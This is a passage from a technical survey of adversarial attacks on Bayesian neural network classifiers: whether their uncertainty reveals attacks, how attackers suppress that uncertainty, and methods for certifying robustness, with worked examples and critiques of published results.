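*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, compares a BNN with an ordinary network and an ensemble on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It uses both FGSM and PGD, but its PGD attack takes only 10 steps of 1/255. Starting from the original image, this attack can change a pixel by at most 10/255, or about 0.04. That is more than the usual budget on CIFAR-10 but well below the 0.1 or 0.3 that other researchers use on MNIST, so the MNIST test is much milder than theirs.

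*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* comes closer to following the advice. It attacks variational BNNs on MNIST with 50 steps of PGD and with a two-stage attack from Feng and colleagues that targets the label first and then the uncertainty. Its attack budgets limit the overall length of the change to the image, not the change to each pixel, so its accuracies cannot be compared directly with the others in this section.

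The same questions arise for other networks that make random predictions. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, add random noise to the internal activations of a network with fixed weights, so their model has no posterior. They use attacked training images to estimate which directions in the activations an attack disturbs most, and put most of the noise in those directions. On FashionMNIST with an attack budget of 0.16, accuracy under PGD was 35% with this noise, 9% with equal noise in every direction and zero without noise.

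They also used a stronger variant of PGD, which left 33%, and Square, an attack that only queries the model, which left 75%. The gradient attacks were more effective, so this network lacks the warning sign that Yuan and colleagues found in BNNs. However, Preble and colleagues don't describe averaging the gradient over the noise at each step. Without averaging, each step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient, which may explain some of the apparent robustness.

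## Can a Bayesian network's uncertainty reveal an attack?

A wrong label does less harm if the network's uncertainty is high, because the user can then reject the input. Accuracy under attack doesn't measure whether uncertainty is high on wrong labels, so a BNN with almost no robust accuracy could still be useful as a detector. Uncertainty reveals many attacks that aren't designed to keep it low. But attackers who take it into account can usually make a BNN confident in a wrong label, and ordinary PGD often has the same effect even though it isn't designed to.

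### Detectors based on dropout

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector on the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. They ran each image through a dropout network $T = 50$ times and measured the variance of the predictions:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|p_i\|_2^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i\Big\|_2^2,$$

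where $p_i$ is the list of label probabilities from run $i$. If every run gives the same probabilities, $U$ is zero. If half the runs give (1, 0) and the other half give (0, 1), it is 0.5. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) also found that dropout uncertainty could tell adversarial images from ordinary ones, but cautioned that the problem needed much more research.

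Feinman and colleagues compared each attacked image with its original and with a copy containing random noise of the same size. The table gives the percentage of attacked images with the higher uncertainty in each comparison. Both iterated attacks are versions of the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD.

| Attack | MNIST, against original | MNIST, against noisy copy | CIFAR-10, against original | CIFAR-10, against noisy copy |
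|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2 | 79.5 | 74.7 | 68.2 |
| Iterated, stops at first error | 99.2 | 99.5 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| Iterated, continues after error | 60.7 | 35.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 88.2 |

An attack that stops at the first error leaves the image close to the boundary between two labels, where small differences among the sampled networks matter most. If the attack continues, the networks can agree on the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the longer attack raised the uncertainty of only 4.0% of images, although it was not designed to evade detection.

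The full detector still caught this attack because it also used a density estimate, which measures how closely an image's internal activations resemble those of training images with the predicted label. Across all attacks, the detector's ROC-AUC was 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so guessing gives 50%.

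Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then attacked a detector based on the dropout measure in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Their standard attack ignored the detector, which caught 75% of the resulting images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. They next combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and attacked that, but the detector still caught 60%. Gradient descent worked badly on the combined function because the uncertainty is computed from probabilities and the rest from raw scores.

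Their successful attack had no separate term for uncertainty. They drew $K$ fixed networks from the dropout distribution and looked for a single change that would make all of them choose the same wrong label $t$, by minimising

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_j(x')_i$ is network $j$'s score for label $i$ before the softmax. If every network confidently chooses $t$, the variance is close to zero. A network's term stops falling once $t$ leads by $\kappa$, after which the search concentrates on the remaining networks. The attack therefore wastes no effort on networks that it has already fooled.

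This attack evaded the detector 98% of the time, but it needed larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which was close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the change remained imperceptible. The MNIST attacks also worked 90% of the time against a second model trained on different data. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and considered this detector the only one not completely broken.

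### Entropy or disagreement?

In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) argued that detectors should use mutual information, which measures disagreement among the sampled networks, instead of total entropy, which is also high for unaltered but ambiguous digits. They showed that the variance in Feinman and colleagues' detector is proportional to the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information.

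They tested both measures on a ResNet-50 that distinguished cats from dogs, with dropout only before the final layer. Against an iterated attack that could change each pixel by up to 5 on a scale of 0 to 255, mutual information had a ROC-AUC of 0.728 and entropy 0.071. A value so far below 0.5 means the attacked images nearly always had lower entropy than the legitimate ones.

Mutual information can never exceed the total entropy, so it is not a separate defence against an attacker, who can lower both by making the averaged prediction confident enough. Suppose there are two labels and the averaged prediction gives the wrong one a probability of 0.99. The total entropy is then about 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is at most 0.08 bits.

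Feng and colleagues later found errors in the code for this experiment. The legitimate examples included noisy images, whose pixel values the code clipped to between 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 255. The clipped images were nearly identical and had very low epistemic uncertainty, so the detector seemed good at distinguishing them from attacked images. The code also ran the normalisation layers in training mode, which may have helped the detector distinguish the groups of images, and applied softmax twice, which weakened the attack. After corrections, detection was no better than random and mutual information had no advantage over entropy.

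Smith and Gal warned that dropout was a crude approximation of the posterior. They found meaningless images that their MNIST network confidently classified as digits, and reduced the problem by combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points. They concluded that dropout was not a convincing defence by itself, but expected better approximations of the posterior to make networks harder to fool.

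### Confident errors from a Gaussian process

Gaussian processes offered a way to study uncertainty without dropout. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, found that even untuned thresholds on a Gaussian process's uncertainty rejected adversarial examples in many cases. A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, attacked the uncertainty as well as the label. They looked for the smallest change that satisfied two conditions:

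$$\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95,\quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta)\le\text{uncertainty}(x).$$

Confidence here means confidence in the wrong label. The search succeeded on every task, although the confidence often ended just below the target, at about 0.948. Requiring low uncertainty as well hardly increased the size of the change needed. For the digits 3 and 8, the average rose from 0.029 to 0.030.

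Grosse and colleagues then showed the same images to a BNN, which misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. But when the BNN misclassified examples made against an ordinary network, its uncertainty was generally high. An attacker without access to a BNN's weights may therefore be able to fool it while keeping its uncertainty low, by making examples against a different Bayesian model. The tasks were small, with two classes each, and the Gaussian process used only 750 training examples.

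### Selective accuracy

Feng and colleagues tested attack detection with HMC and three variational methods. Half of their test images were clean and half were attacked. They rejected the inputs with the highest predictive entropy and measured selective accuracy, the accuracy on the remaining inputs. They then averaged selective accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

Suppose the classifier is right about every clean image and wrong about every attacked one. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so the selective accuracy is

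$$A(r) = \begin{cases} 0.5/(1-r) & \text{if } r \le 0.5,\\ 1 & \text{if } r > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

Feng and colleagues give reference points of 87.5% for a perfect detector, 50% for a random one and 12.5% for an inverted one, which rejects the clean images first. The highest and lowest figures are based on accuracy changing linearly until half the inputs are rejected, but the actual change is not linear. For example, if a perfect detector rejects 50 images from a set of 100 clean and 100 attacked ones, 100 of the remaining 150 are classified correctly. Accuracy is then 66.7%, not the 75% that a straight line would give. Averaging the exact curve gives $0.5 + 0.5\ln 2$, or about 84.7%, for a perfect detector and about 15.3% for an inverted one.

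### First the label, then the uncertainty

Their strongest attack, PGD+, has two stages:

1. Take 40 PGD steps that raise the loss of the averaged prediction, using the BNN's original prediction as the label.
2. Starting from the result, take 40 more steps that lower the predictive entropy, while staying within the budget around the original image.

The second stage doesn't usually undo the first, because once a wrong label has the highest probability, raising that probability further is often the easiest way to lower the entropy. Feng and colleagues found this order more effective than 80 steps against accuracy alone, or than attacking a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty. It also doesn't require the attacker to know the true label.

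The table gives average selective accuracy in per cent for the same networks and attack budgets as in the accuracy tests. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to the attack budget.

| Method | MNIST, noise | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, two-stage | FashionMNIST, two-stage | CIFAR-10, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.95 | 86.67 | 63.16 | 60.16 | 41.30 | n/a |
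| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.97 | 83.33 | 24.58 | 27.33 | 28.89 | 19.73 |
| VI | 99.98 | 74.98 | 35.28 | 20.28 | 24.92 | 19.89 |
| Function-space VI | 98.84 | 88.53 | 38.79 | 17.52 | 24.17 | 20.09 |

HMC's drop from 99.95% under noise to 60.16% under an attack of the same size shows how much more harm the attack does, but it only partly reflects worse detection. The network still classifies almost all the noisy images correctly, so its score on them is high whichever images it rejects.

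The FGSM results also need a different scale, because the HMC network still classified about 21% of the attacked images correctly. A random detector would score about 60% and a perfect one about 91%. The HMC network's 86.67% therefore reflects good detection, and researchers who tested only FGSM could reasonably have concluded that uncertainty reveals attacks.

Under PGD, the three variational methods fell well below 50%, although the attack targeted only the label. PGD raises the loss by taking probability away from the correct label, and if most of that probability goes to one wrong label, the entropy falls. The second stage made little difference in some cases and even helped the detector slightly for dropout on MNIST.

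HMC did best on both datasets where Feng and colleagues tested it. It scored 60.16% on MNIST, about 30% of the way from a random detector to a perfect one. On FashionMNIST it scored 41.30%, so rejecting images at random would have worked better than relying on its uncertainty. HMC's lead suggests that better sampling helps somewhat. The chains were short, so the exact posterior might do better, but a stronger attack might lower both scores.

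Claims of near-perfect detection also call for caution on theoretical grounds. Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Florian Tramèr showing how to turn a strong detector into a robust classifier. Suppose a detector accepts every clean image and rejects every misclassified image within $\epsilon$ of a clean one. If an attacker moves a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to produce $x'$, we can search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for an image that the detector accepts, and use the classifier's label for that image. The search must succeed because $x$ is in range. Any accepted image is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so its label must be right. The search would take far too long in practice, but because such a detector would imply a robust classifier, strong detection claims deserve as much scrutiny as claims of robust accuracy.

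### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

Detecting semantic shift is one of the main uses of BNNs, and Feng and colleagues were the first to attack BNNs used this way. They mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, such as digits and clothing for a network trained on MNIST. The attacker used PGD to change only the unfamiliar images, lowering the entropy of the network's predictions on them.

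The figures are average selective accuracies, in per cent, again under noise and under an attack of the same size. The unfamiliar images came from FashionMNIST for the MNIST network, MNIST for the FashionMNIST network and SVHN for the CIFAR-10 network.

| Method | MNIST, noise | MNIST, attack | FashionMNIST, noise | FashionMNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
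| HMC | 83.65 | 47.16 | 79.04 | 45.14 | n/a | n/a |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.84 | 20.01 | 78.26 | 21.40 | 78.18 | 15.31 |
| VI | 83.83 | 18.03 | 76.66 | 16.81 | 78.30 | 15.33 |
| Function-space VI | 84.17 | 15.45 | 79.97 | 15.15 | 80.72 | 15.24 |

The noise comparison does measure detection here, because an unfamiliar image has no correct label with or without noise. On MNIST, all four methods were nearly perfect with noise. Under attack, function-space VI fell from 84.17% to 15.45%, so it rejected nearly all the real digits before the clothing images. HMC fell from 83.65% to 47.16%, slightly worse than random.

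An attacker can therefore disable the tool that is supposed to flag natural shift. Good performance on unfamiliar but unaltered images is weak evidence of good performance on altered ones. The damage depends on how the system selects inputs to reject. If it uses a fixed entropy threshold, the altered images get through and it treats legitimate inputs as before. If it sends a fixed share of inputs to human reviewers, the altered images get through and more legitimate inputs go to the reviewers.

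Researchers had broken similar safeguards in other models. According to Feng and colleagues, Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv (2021) raised the uncertainty of correctly classified images and lowered that of misclassified ones, in ordinary and dropout networks. This attack requires the true labels. It leaves accuracy unchanged, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal it. Huimin Zeng and colleagues (2022) attacked the uncertainty of deep ensembles on unfamiliar data.

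### Choosing the whole predictive distribution

Pablo Arce, Roi Naveiro and David Ríos Insua generalise these attacks in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. Their attacker picks a target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and looks for the allowed input whose prediction is closest to it:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid x',\mathcal{D})\big).$$

If the target puts all its probability on one label $k$, the divergence equals $-\log p(k\mid x',\mathcal{D})$, so making the model certain of $k$ is the same as an ordinary attack that aims for label $k$. If the target spreads its probability evenly, the attack makes the model uncertain about an input it would normally classify with confidence. In regression, the attacker can choose both the mean and the variance of the prediction.

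They tested the method on a small variational BNN, with two hidden layers of ten units, trained on MNIST. The unfamiliar images were letters from the notMNIST dataset. A change of length 0.5 raised the entropy of digits so much that entropy was nearly useless for telling them from letters. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is about 0.018 per pixel, compared with the 0.3 per pixel that Feng and colleagues allowed. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but a change of the same length nearly removed the difference in entropy between the two datasets.

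Raising uncertainty is probably easier in classification because the attacker can move an image towards a boundary between labels, where entropy is high even close to the training data. Linear regression has no such boundaries. With independent inputs of variance 1 and noise of variance 1, the predictive variance after training on $n$ examples is roughly

$$1 + \frac{\|x\|_2^2}{n}.$$

To raise it to 4, the attacker must move the input to about $\sqrt{3n}$ from the centre of the data, which is 5.5 for 10 examples and 55 for 1,000. Arce and colleagues therefore expected such attacks to fail with a large training set, and used 10 examples to study them. They also found that the attack is possible with 1,000 examples when the inputs are strongly correlated, because the data then contain little information about some directions.

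Another test used a BNN that predicts wine quality from chemical measurements. The attacker tried to double the predicted mean and quadruple the variance. With a budget of 0.7, the predicted probability that the quality exceeded 7.5 rose from almost zero to over 0.9. This false prediction came with more uncertainty, but a buyer who looked only at that probability would still have been misled.

The attacker didn't need complete knowledge of this model. When the goal was to raise the wine's predicted value from 1.4 to 3, an attacker who didn't know the architecture did about as well as one who knew everything. An attacker with only a third of the training data had a typical error relative to the target of 0.73. But in a separate linear regression test, an attacker with different data and a different prior never managed to raise the uncertainty. Secrecy helped in some cases, but Arce and colleagues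 consider it only a partial defence.

### Recent attacks and defences

Attackers can also change uncertainty before deployment. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes attacks that delete or duplicate training examples to widen or narrow the posterior over a chosen parameter. Duplicates narrow it because each copy counts as new evidence. With a very broad prior, for example, duplicating every observation halves the posterior variance of an estimated average without adding any information. A model trained on such data would be overconfident even about unaltered inputs.

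Some recent papers still report evidence that detection works. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty rose sharply when FGSM, PGD and a related attack targeted a classifier of facial attributes, and calls it a reliable warning signal. These attacks try to change the predicted label, so the result doesn't show whether the signal would survive an attack on the uncertainty itself. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites a network that was less confident in its errors on ImageNet-A than an ordinary network was. But ImageNet-A is a fixed set of images chosen because they cause errors, and they weren't tailored to the network under test, so the result is evidence about difficult natural inputs.

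By contrast, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that attacks reduced uncertainty in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Three strong attacks, again aimed at the label, lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets with a budget of only 1/255. The paper's proposed defence, UCAT, trains the model on attacked images and restores higher uncertainty on them.

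*AEGIS* (2026) proposes a detector for vision sensors that uses evidential learning, in which a single network outputs a distribution over label probabilities without sampling weights. Feng and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Anna-Kathrin Kopetzki and colleagues broke both the accuracy and the semantic shift detection of such models. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* notes that Bayesian models give attackers more possible targets, including the whole predictive distribution.

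## How can a trained Bayesian network be proved robust around an input?

A failed attack doesn't prove that an input is safe. In the tests by Carbone and colleagues, PGD missed adversarial examples that random changes found. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems with counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find.

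A certificate is a proof that covers every input in the $\epsilon$-ball. The methods below are sound but incomplete, meaning that any proof they find is valid, but they may fail to find one for a robust input. Some inputs therefore remain undecided, with neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example.

### Two properties to prove

Let $B$ be the $\epsilon$-ball around an input with correct label $c$, and call a network safe if it chooses $c$ everywhere in $B$. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, study the posterior probability that a sampled network is safe:

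$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[f(\tilde{x},w)\text{ chooses }c\text{ for all }\tilde{x}\in B\big].$$

This is called probabilistic robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) adds decision robustness, which holds if the averaged prediction is $c$ everywhere in $B$.

The two can differ. Suppose there are two labels, three equally probable networks and, for simplicity, only three inputs in the ball. The table gives the probability of the correct label.

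| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Network B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Network C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Every network makes an error somewhere, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero, but the averaged prediction is right for all three inputs. Conversely, if two networks give the correct label 0.6 everywhere and the third gives it 0.05 at one input, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is two thirds, but the average at that input is 0.42 and the prediction is wrong.

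Probabilistic robustness implies decision robustness only if the safe networks are confident enough. If a share $P$ of the networks gives the correct label a probability above $a$ throughout the ball, the average probability of that label over all the networks is at least $aP$. With $a = 0.6$ and $P = 0.9$ this is 0.54, which is enough to guarantee the correct decision when there are two labels. If the safe networks give the correct label a probability only just above 0.5, even $P = 0.99$ is not enough.

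Certified accuracy for a BNN depends on decision robustness, because the user receives the averaged prediction. Probabilistic robustness describes a single network drawn at random.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to cover a whole ball is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take one neuron with inputs (0.6, 0.4), weights (1, −2) and a bias of 0.5. Its score is $0.6 - 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.3$. With a budget of 0.1, the first input can be anywhere in [0.5, 0.7] and the second anywhere in [0.3, 0.5]. The score is lowest when the first input is low and the second is high, and highest in the opposite case:

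$$0.5 - 2(0.5) + 0.5 = 0, \qquad 0.7 - 2(0.3) + 0.5 = 0.6.$$

The score therefore lies in [0, 0.6] for every input in the ball.

A BNN's weights vary too. If each weight can differ by 0.1 from its central value, the weights lie in [0.9, 1.1] and [−2.1, −1.9]. The product of a weight and an input reaches its extremes when both are at an end of their ranges, so it is enough to check four combinations for each product:

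$$w_1x_1 \in [0.45,\, 0.77], \qquad w_2x_2 \in [-1.05,\, -0.57].$$

Adding these ranges and the bias gives a score in [−0.10, 0.70] for every input in the ball and every pair of weights in the box. If safety required a score above −0.05, IBP would prove safety for the central weights but not for the whole box.

A ReLU unit replaces negative scores with zero, so its output lies in [0, 0.70], and this range becomes an input to the next layer. The proof is complete if the correct label's lowest possible score at the last layer is above every other label's highest possible score.

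The ranges for a single neuron are exact, but IBP loses accuracy from layer to layer because it ignores that units depend on the same inputs. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input in [0.5, 0.7], and the output is their difference. The true output is always zero, but IBP gives [−0.2, 0.2]. Linear bound propagation (LBP) avoids this error by bounding each unit with linear functions of the inputs and weights. It usually gives tighter ranges than IBP, but the computation it needs grows quadratically with the number of layers rather than linearly.

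### Adding up boxes of safe weights

$P_{\text{safe}}$ is the posterior probability of the set of all safe weights. That set has a complicated shape that nobody can compute exactly, so Wicker and colleagues fill part of it with boxes:

1. Draw a weight setting $w_i$ from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it that reaches $\lambda$ standard deviations in each direction for every weight.
3. Pass the input ball and the weight box through the network together, using IBP or LBP.
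4. If the result shows that every network in the box is safe, keep the box.
5. Repeat, and add up the posterior probability of the kept boxes without counting overlaps twice.

The total is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. For a variational posterior with independent Gaussian weights, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight,

$$P(\text{box}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n_w}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right],$$

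where $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the box's limits for weight $j$, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are that weight's mean and standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian.

The 2023 paper adds an upper bound. It attacks a sampled network, then checks whether every network in the surrounding box errs at the input the attack found. A single such input makes the whole box unsafe. The bound is 1 minus the probability of the unsafe boxes.

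For decision robustness, Wicker and colleagues bound the averaged probability of the correct label from below by

$$\sum_i P(J_i)\min_{\tilde{x}\in B,\; w\in J_i} p(c\mid\tilde{x},w),$$

where the $J_i$ are non-overlapping boxes, safe or not. Weights outside the boxes count as giving the correct label no probability at all. In the upper bound for a wrong label, the same weights count as giving that label a probability of 1. If the boxes hold a share $m$ of the posterior, the correct label's lower bound is therefore at most $m$ and each wrong label's upper bound is at least $1-m$. A certificate is possible only if the boxes hold more than half of the posterior.

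The bound is also weak because it finds the worst input separately for each box, which better coverage can't fix. In the three-network example, the worst value for each network is 0.1, so the lower bound on the average is 0.1, although the true average never falls below 0.63. The method misses robustness that comes from networks failing at different inputs, which is one of the main hopes for Bayesian averaging. With two labels, it can certify the average only if the networks' separate worst-case probabilities for the correct label average more than 0.5.

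The same bounds can prove that a BNN stays uncertain. If the upper bound on every label's probability is below some threshold throughout the ball around an unfamiliar image, no attack within the budget can make the network confident. This would rule out the attacks by Feng and colleagues that made clothing look like digits to the network. With a threshold of 0.4, the boxes would have to contain more than 60% of the posterior probability.

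### Small boxes hold almost nothing

A range of one standard deviation on either side of the mean holds 68% of a Gaussian's probability. With 1,000 independent weights, a box of that width holds

$$0.683^{1000} \approx 10^{-166}$$

of the posterior. Adding more boxes doesn't help, since even a billion of them would hold at most $10^{-157}$. The boxes have to be wider, and for large networks the probability changes very abruptly with width. The table shows this for a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and ten outputs, which has 101,770 weights including biases. Each box is centred on the posterior mean, the best possible position.

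| Reach in standard deviations | Share of the posterior |
|---|---|
| 3 | $3\times10^{-120}$ |
| 4 | 0.16% |
| 4.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 94% |

A useful certificate for this network needs a box that extends about 4.5 standard deviations for every weight, and IBP or LBP must then show that all the networks inside it are safe. Whether this is feasible depends on the posterior's width. Suppose an image's pixel brightnesses add up to 100. If every weight has a standard deviation of 0.001, the weight ranges alone let each hidden unit's score move by $100 \times 4.5 \times 0.001 = 0.45$ either way. If the standard deviation is 0.00001, the score moves by only 0.0045. The second BNN is far easier to certify, but mainly because its weights vary so little that it is almost a single network.

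Several published figures are in doubt because of an error in the public code for the 2020 paper. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that the code calculated the total probability incorrectly. It merged the boxes' ranges for each weight separately, then multiplied the probabilities of the merged ranges. Suppose there are two weights, with one box covering the lower half of both distributions and another covering the upper half of both. Each box holds a quarter of the probability, so together they hold half. The code would merge the two halves into the full range for each weight and return 1.

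The 2020 paper claimed that its method could certify BNNs with millions of weights in a few minutes. Batten and colleagues tested networks from that paper using the corrected code. The largest one they tested, with about 1.9 million weights, had an average lower bound of 0.0% at a budget of just 0.001.

The variational results in the 2023 paper have a related problem. On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues used the 128-unit network from the table above and five boxes, each reaching 2.5 standard deviations. They report that the lower bound on the correct label's probability stayed above 0.5, on average, up to a budget of 0.075. But by their own formula, five such boxes contain only about $10^{-552}$ of the posterior probability, and the lower bound can't exceed that.

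Their largest demonstration concerns aircraft collision avoidance, with 40 small networks and 1.8 million regions of the input space. They report a $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 98% for 74.0% of the regions and below 5% for 20.6%. The boxes had the same width, and five of them would contain less than a millionth of the posterior probability even for networks of this size. In a third result, they certify 53.8% of 250 images at a budget of 2/255, using only three boxes, for a convolutional network with 471,000 weights that distinguishes two kinds of traffic sign. The method is sound, but none of these figures follows from the settings that the paper gives, so they are poor evidence of what the method can certify.

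### Growing the boxes

Batten and colleagues let the size of each box depend on the image. Their first algorithm, pure iterative expansion (PIE), begins with a small box around a sampled weight setting and tests it with LBP. If LBP proves the box safe, PIE widens it by a fixed step and tests again, stopping when LBP can no longer prove safety. With the same samples and starting width, the result can never be worse than with fixed boxes.

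The second algorithm, gradient-guided iterative expansion (GIE), calculates how each weight affects the margin between the correct label and a rival, then extends the box further in directions that increase the margin or leave it unchanged. For example, a weight that feeds an inactive ReLU unit can change somewhat without affecting the output. Calculating the margin's gradient adds at most 3.3% to the running time.

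The table gives the average lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ in per cent. Every method had the same number of LBP calls per image, and the fixed boxes had the best width found in a search. "2×256" means two hidden layers of 256 units.

| Network | Budget | Accuracy, no attack | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1×128 | 0.025 | 96 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, 1×256 | 0.025 | 94 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
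| MNIST, 1×512 | 0.025 | 94 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, 2×256 | 0.001 | 92 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| MNIST, 2×512 | 0.001 | 82 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST, 2×1024 | 0.001 | 68 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, 2×50, wider posterior | 0.01 | 96 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST, 2×150, wider posterior | 0.001 | 92 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 72 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

Growing the boxes more than doubles the bound for the networks with one hidden layer. Most of the gain comes from the growth itself, while the gradient adds a few points on MNIST and 8.5 on CIFAR-10. On one CIFAR-10 image, however, the gradient raises the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%.

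The budgets here are very small, at most 0.025, whereas attacks on MNIST usually have a budget of 0.1 or 0.3. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the ball contains no other 8-bit image. For CIFAR-10 the budget is zero, so the certificate covers only the unaltered image and proves that, on average, at least 35.6% of the posterior classifies it correctly.

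The first six networks come from the 2020 paper, and their weights have standard deviations of about 0.00001. Batten and colleagues trained the two MNIST networks that have wider posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.001, to be more typical of BNNs. Even these posteriors are narrow compared with their prior, which has a standard deviation of 1.

For the 1×256 network, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound either above 99.9% or below 0.1%. This fits the abrupt change in the table of box widths, where widening the box by half a standard deviation raises its share of the posterior from almost none to half. For most of the networks, the bounds were still below the values that Batten and colleagues estimated by sampling networks and checking each one with IBP, so part of the posterior is safe but outside the boxes.

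### Guarantees without weight boxes

Sampling gives a weaker kind of guarantee but avoids the problem of scale. In 2019, Luca Cardelli and colleagues proposed estimating the probability that a sampled network has an adversarial example near a given input, with statistical limits on the error. One draws networks from the posterior, checks each of them over the whole ball and counts how many are safe. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of safe networks in the sample is within $\theta$ of $P_{\text{safe}}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of independent draws is at least

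$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\theta^2}.$$

Estimating $P_{\text{safe}}$ to within 0.05 with 99% confidence requires 1,060 networks, however many weights each network has. This leaves a 1% chance, $\delta$, that the error is larger. Wicker and colleagues object that this may not be good enough where safety is critical, but only about 4,300 networks are needed to reduce $\delta$ to one in a billion. An error of 0.05 is also modest compared with the gap that the boxes leave. If the check on each network is incomplete, the method estimates a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

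With HMC, the BNN in use is a finite list of $N$ networks. Each network is a box of zero width with probability $1/N$, so the boxes cover all the probability and the certificate holds with certainty for that list. In the collision-avoidance study, computing a bound took 0.073 seconds with HMC and 0.544 seconds with variational inference. The gap between the upper and lower bounds for HMC averaged 0.11 but reached 0.72 for some inputs.

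On average, the HMC networks also had higher lower bounds than the variational ones, which Wicker and colleagues take as further evidence that HMC is more robust. The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion, because the variational bounds have to allow for ranges of weights and for the part of the posterior outside the boxes, so they would be lower even if the two BNNs were equally robust.

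Leonard Berrada and colleagues (2021) bound the averaged prediction by treating verification as an optimisation problem. A standard technique, Lagrangian duality, replaces the equations that connect the layers with penalties for violating them. Each penalty is usually proportional to the violation, but they allow more general functions. The best choice of functions would give an exact answer, and simpler choices give valid bounds that are easier to compute.

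According to Wicker and colleagues, this method applies only if the posterior is clipped to a finite range. Clipping removes the coverage problem. Without it, a box extending three standard deviations from the mean in each weight holds about 7% of a Gaussian posterior over 1,000 weights. If every weight is clipped at three standard deviations, the same box holds the whole posterior. The certificate then applies to the clipped BNN, which is reasonable as long as the clipped BNN is the one used.

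BNN-DP, which Steven Adams and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses dynamic programming to split the problem into a sequence of smaller ones, one layer at a time. It uses bound propagation and simplified, convex versions of each layer to compute upper and lower bounds on the BNN's prediction over the whole input ball. Because it bounds the prediction itself, it addresses decision robustness, whereas PIE and GIE address probabilistic robustness. BNN-DP's results therefore can't be ranked against those of PIE and GIE, even at the same budget.

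### What ordinary networks allow

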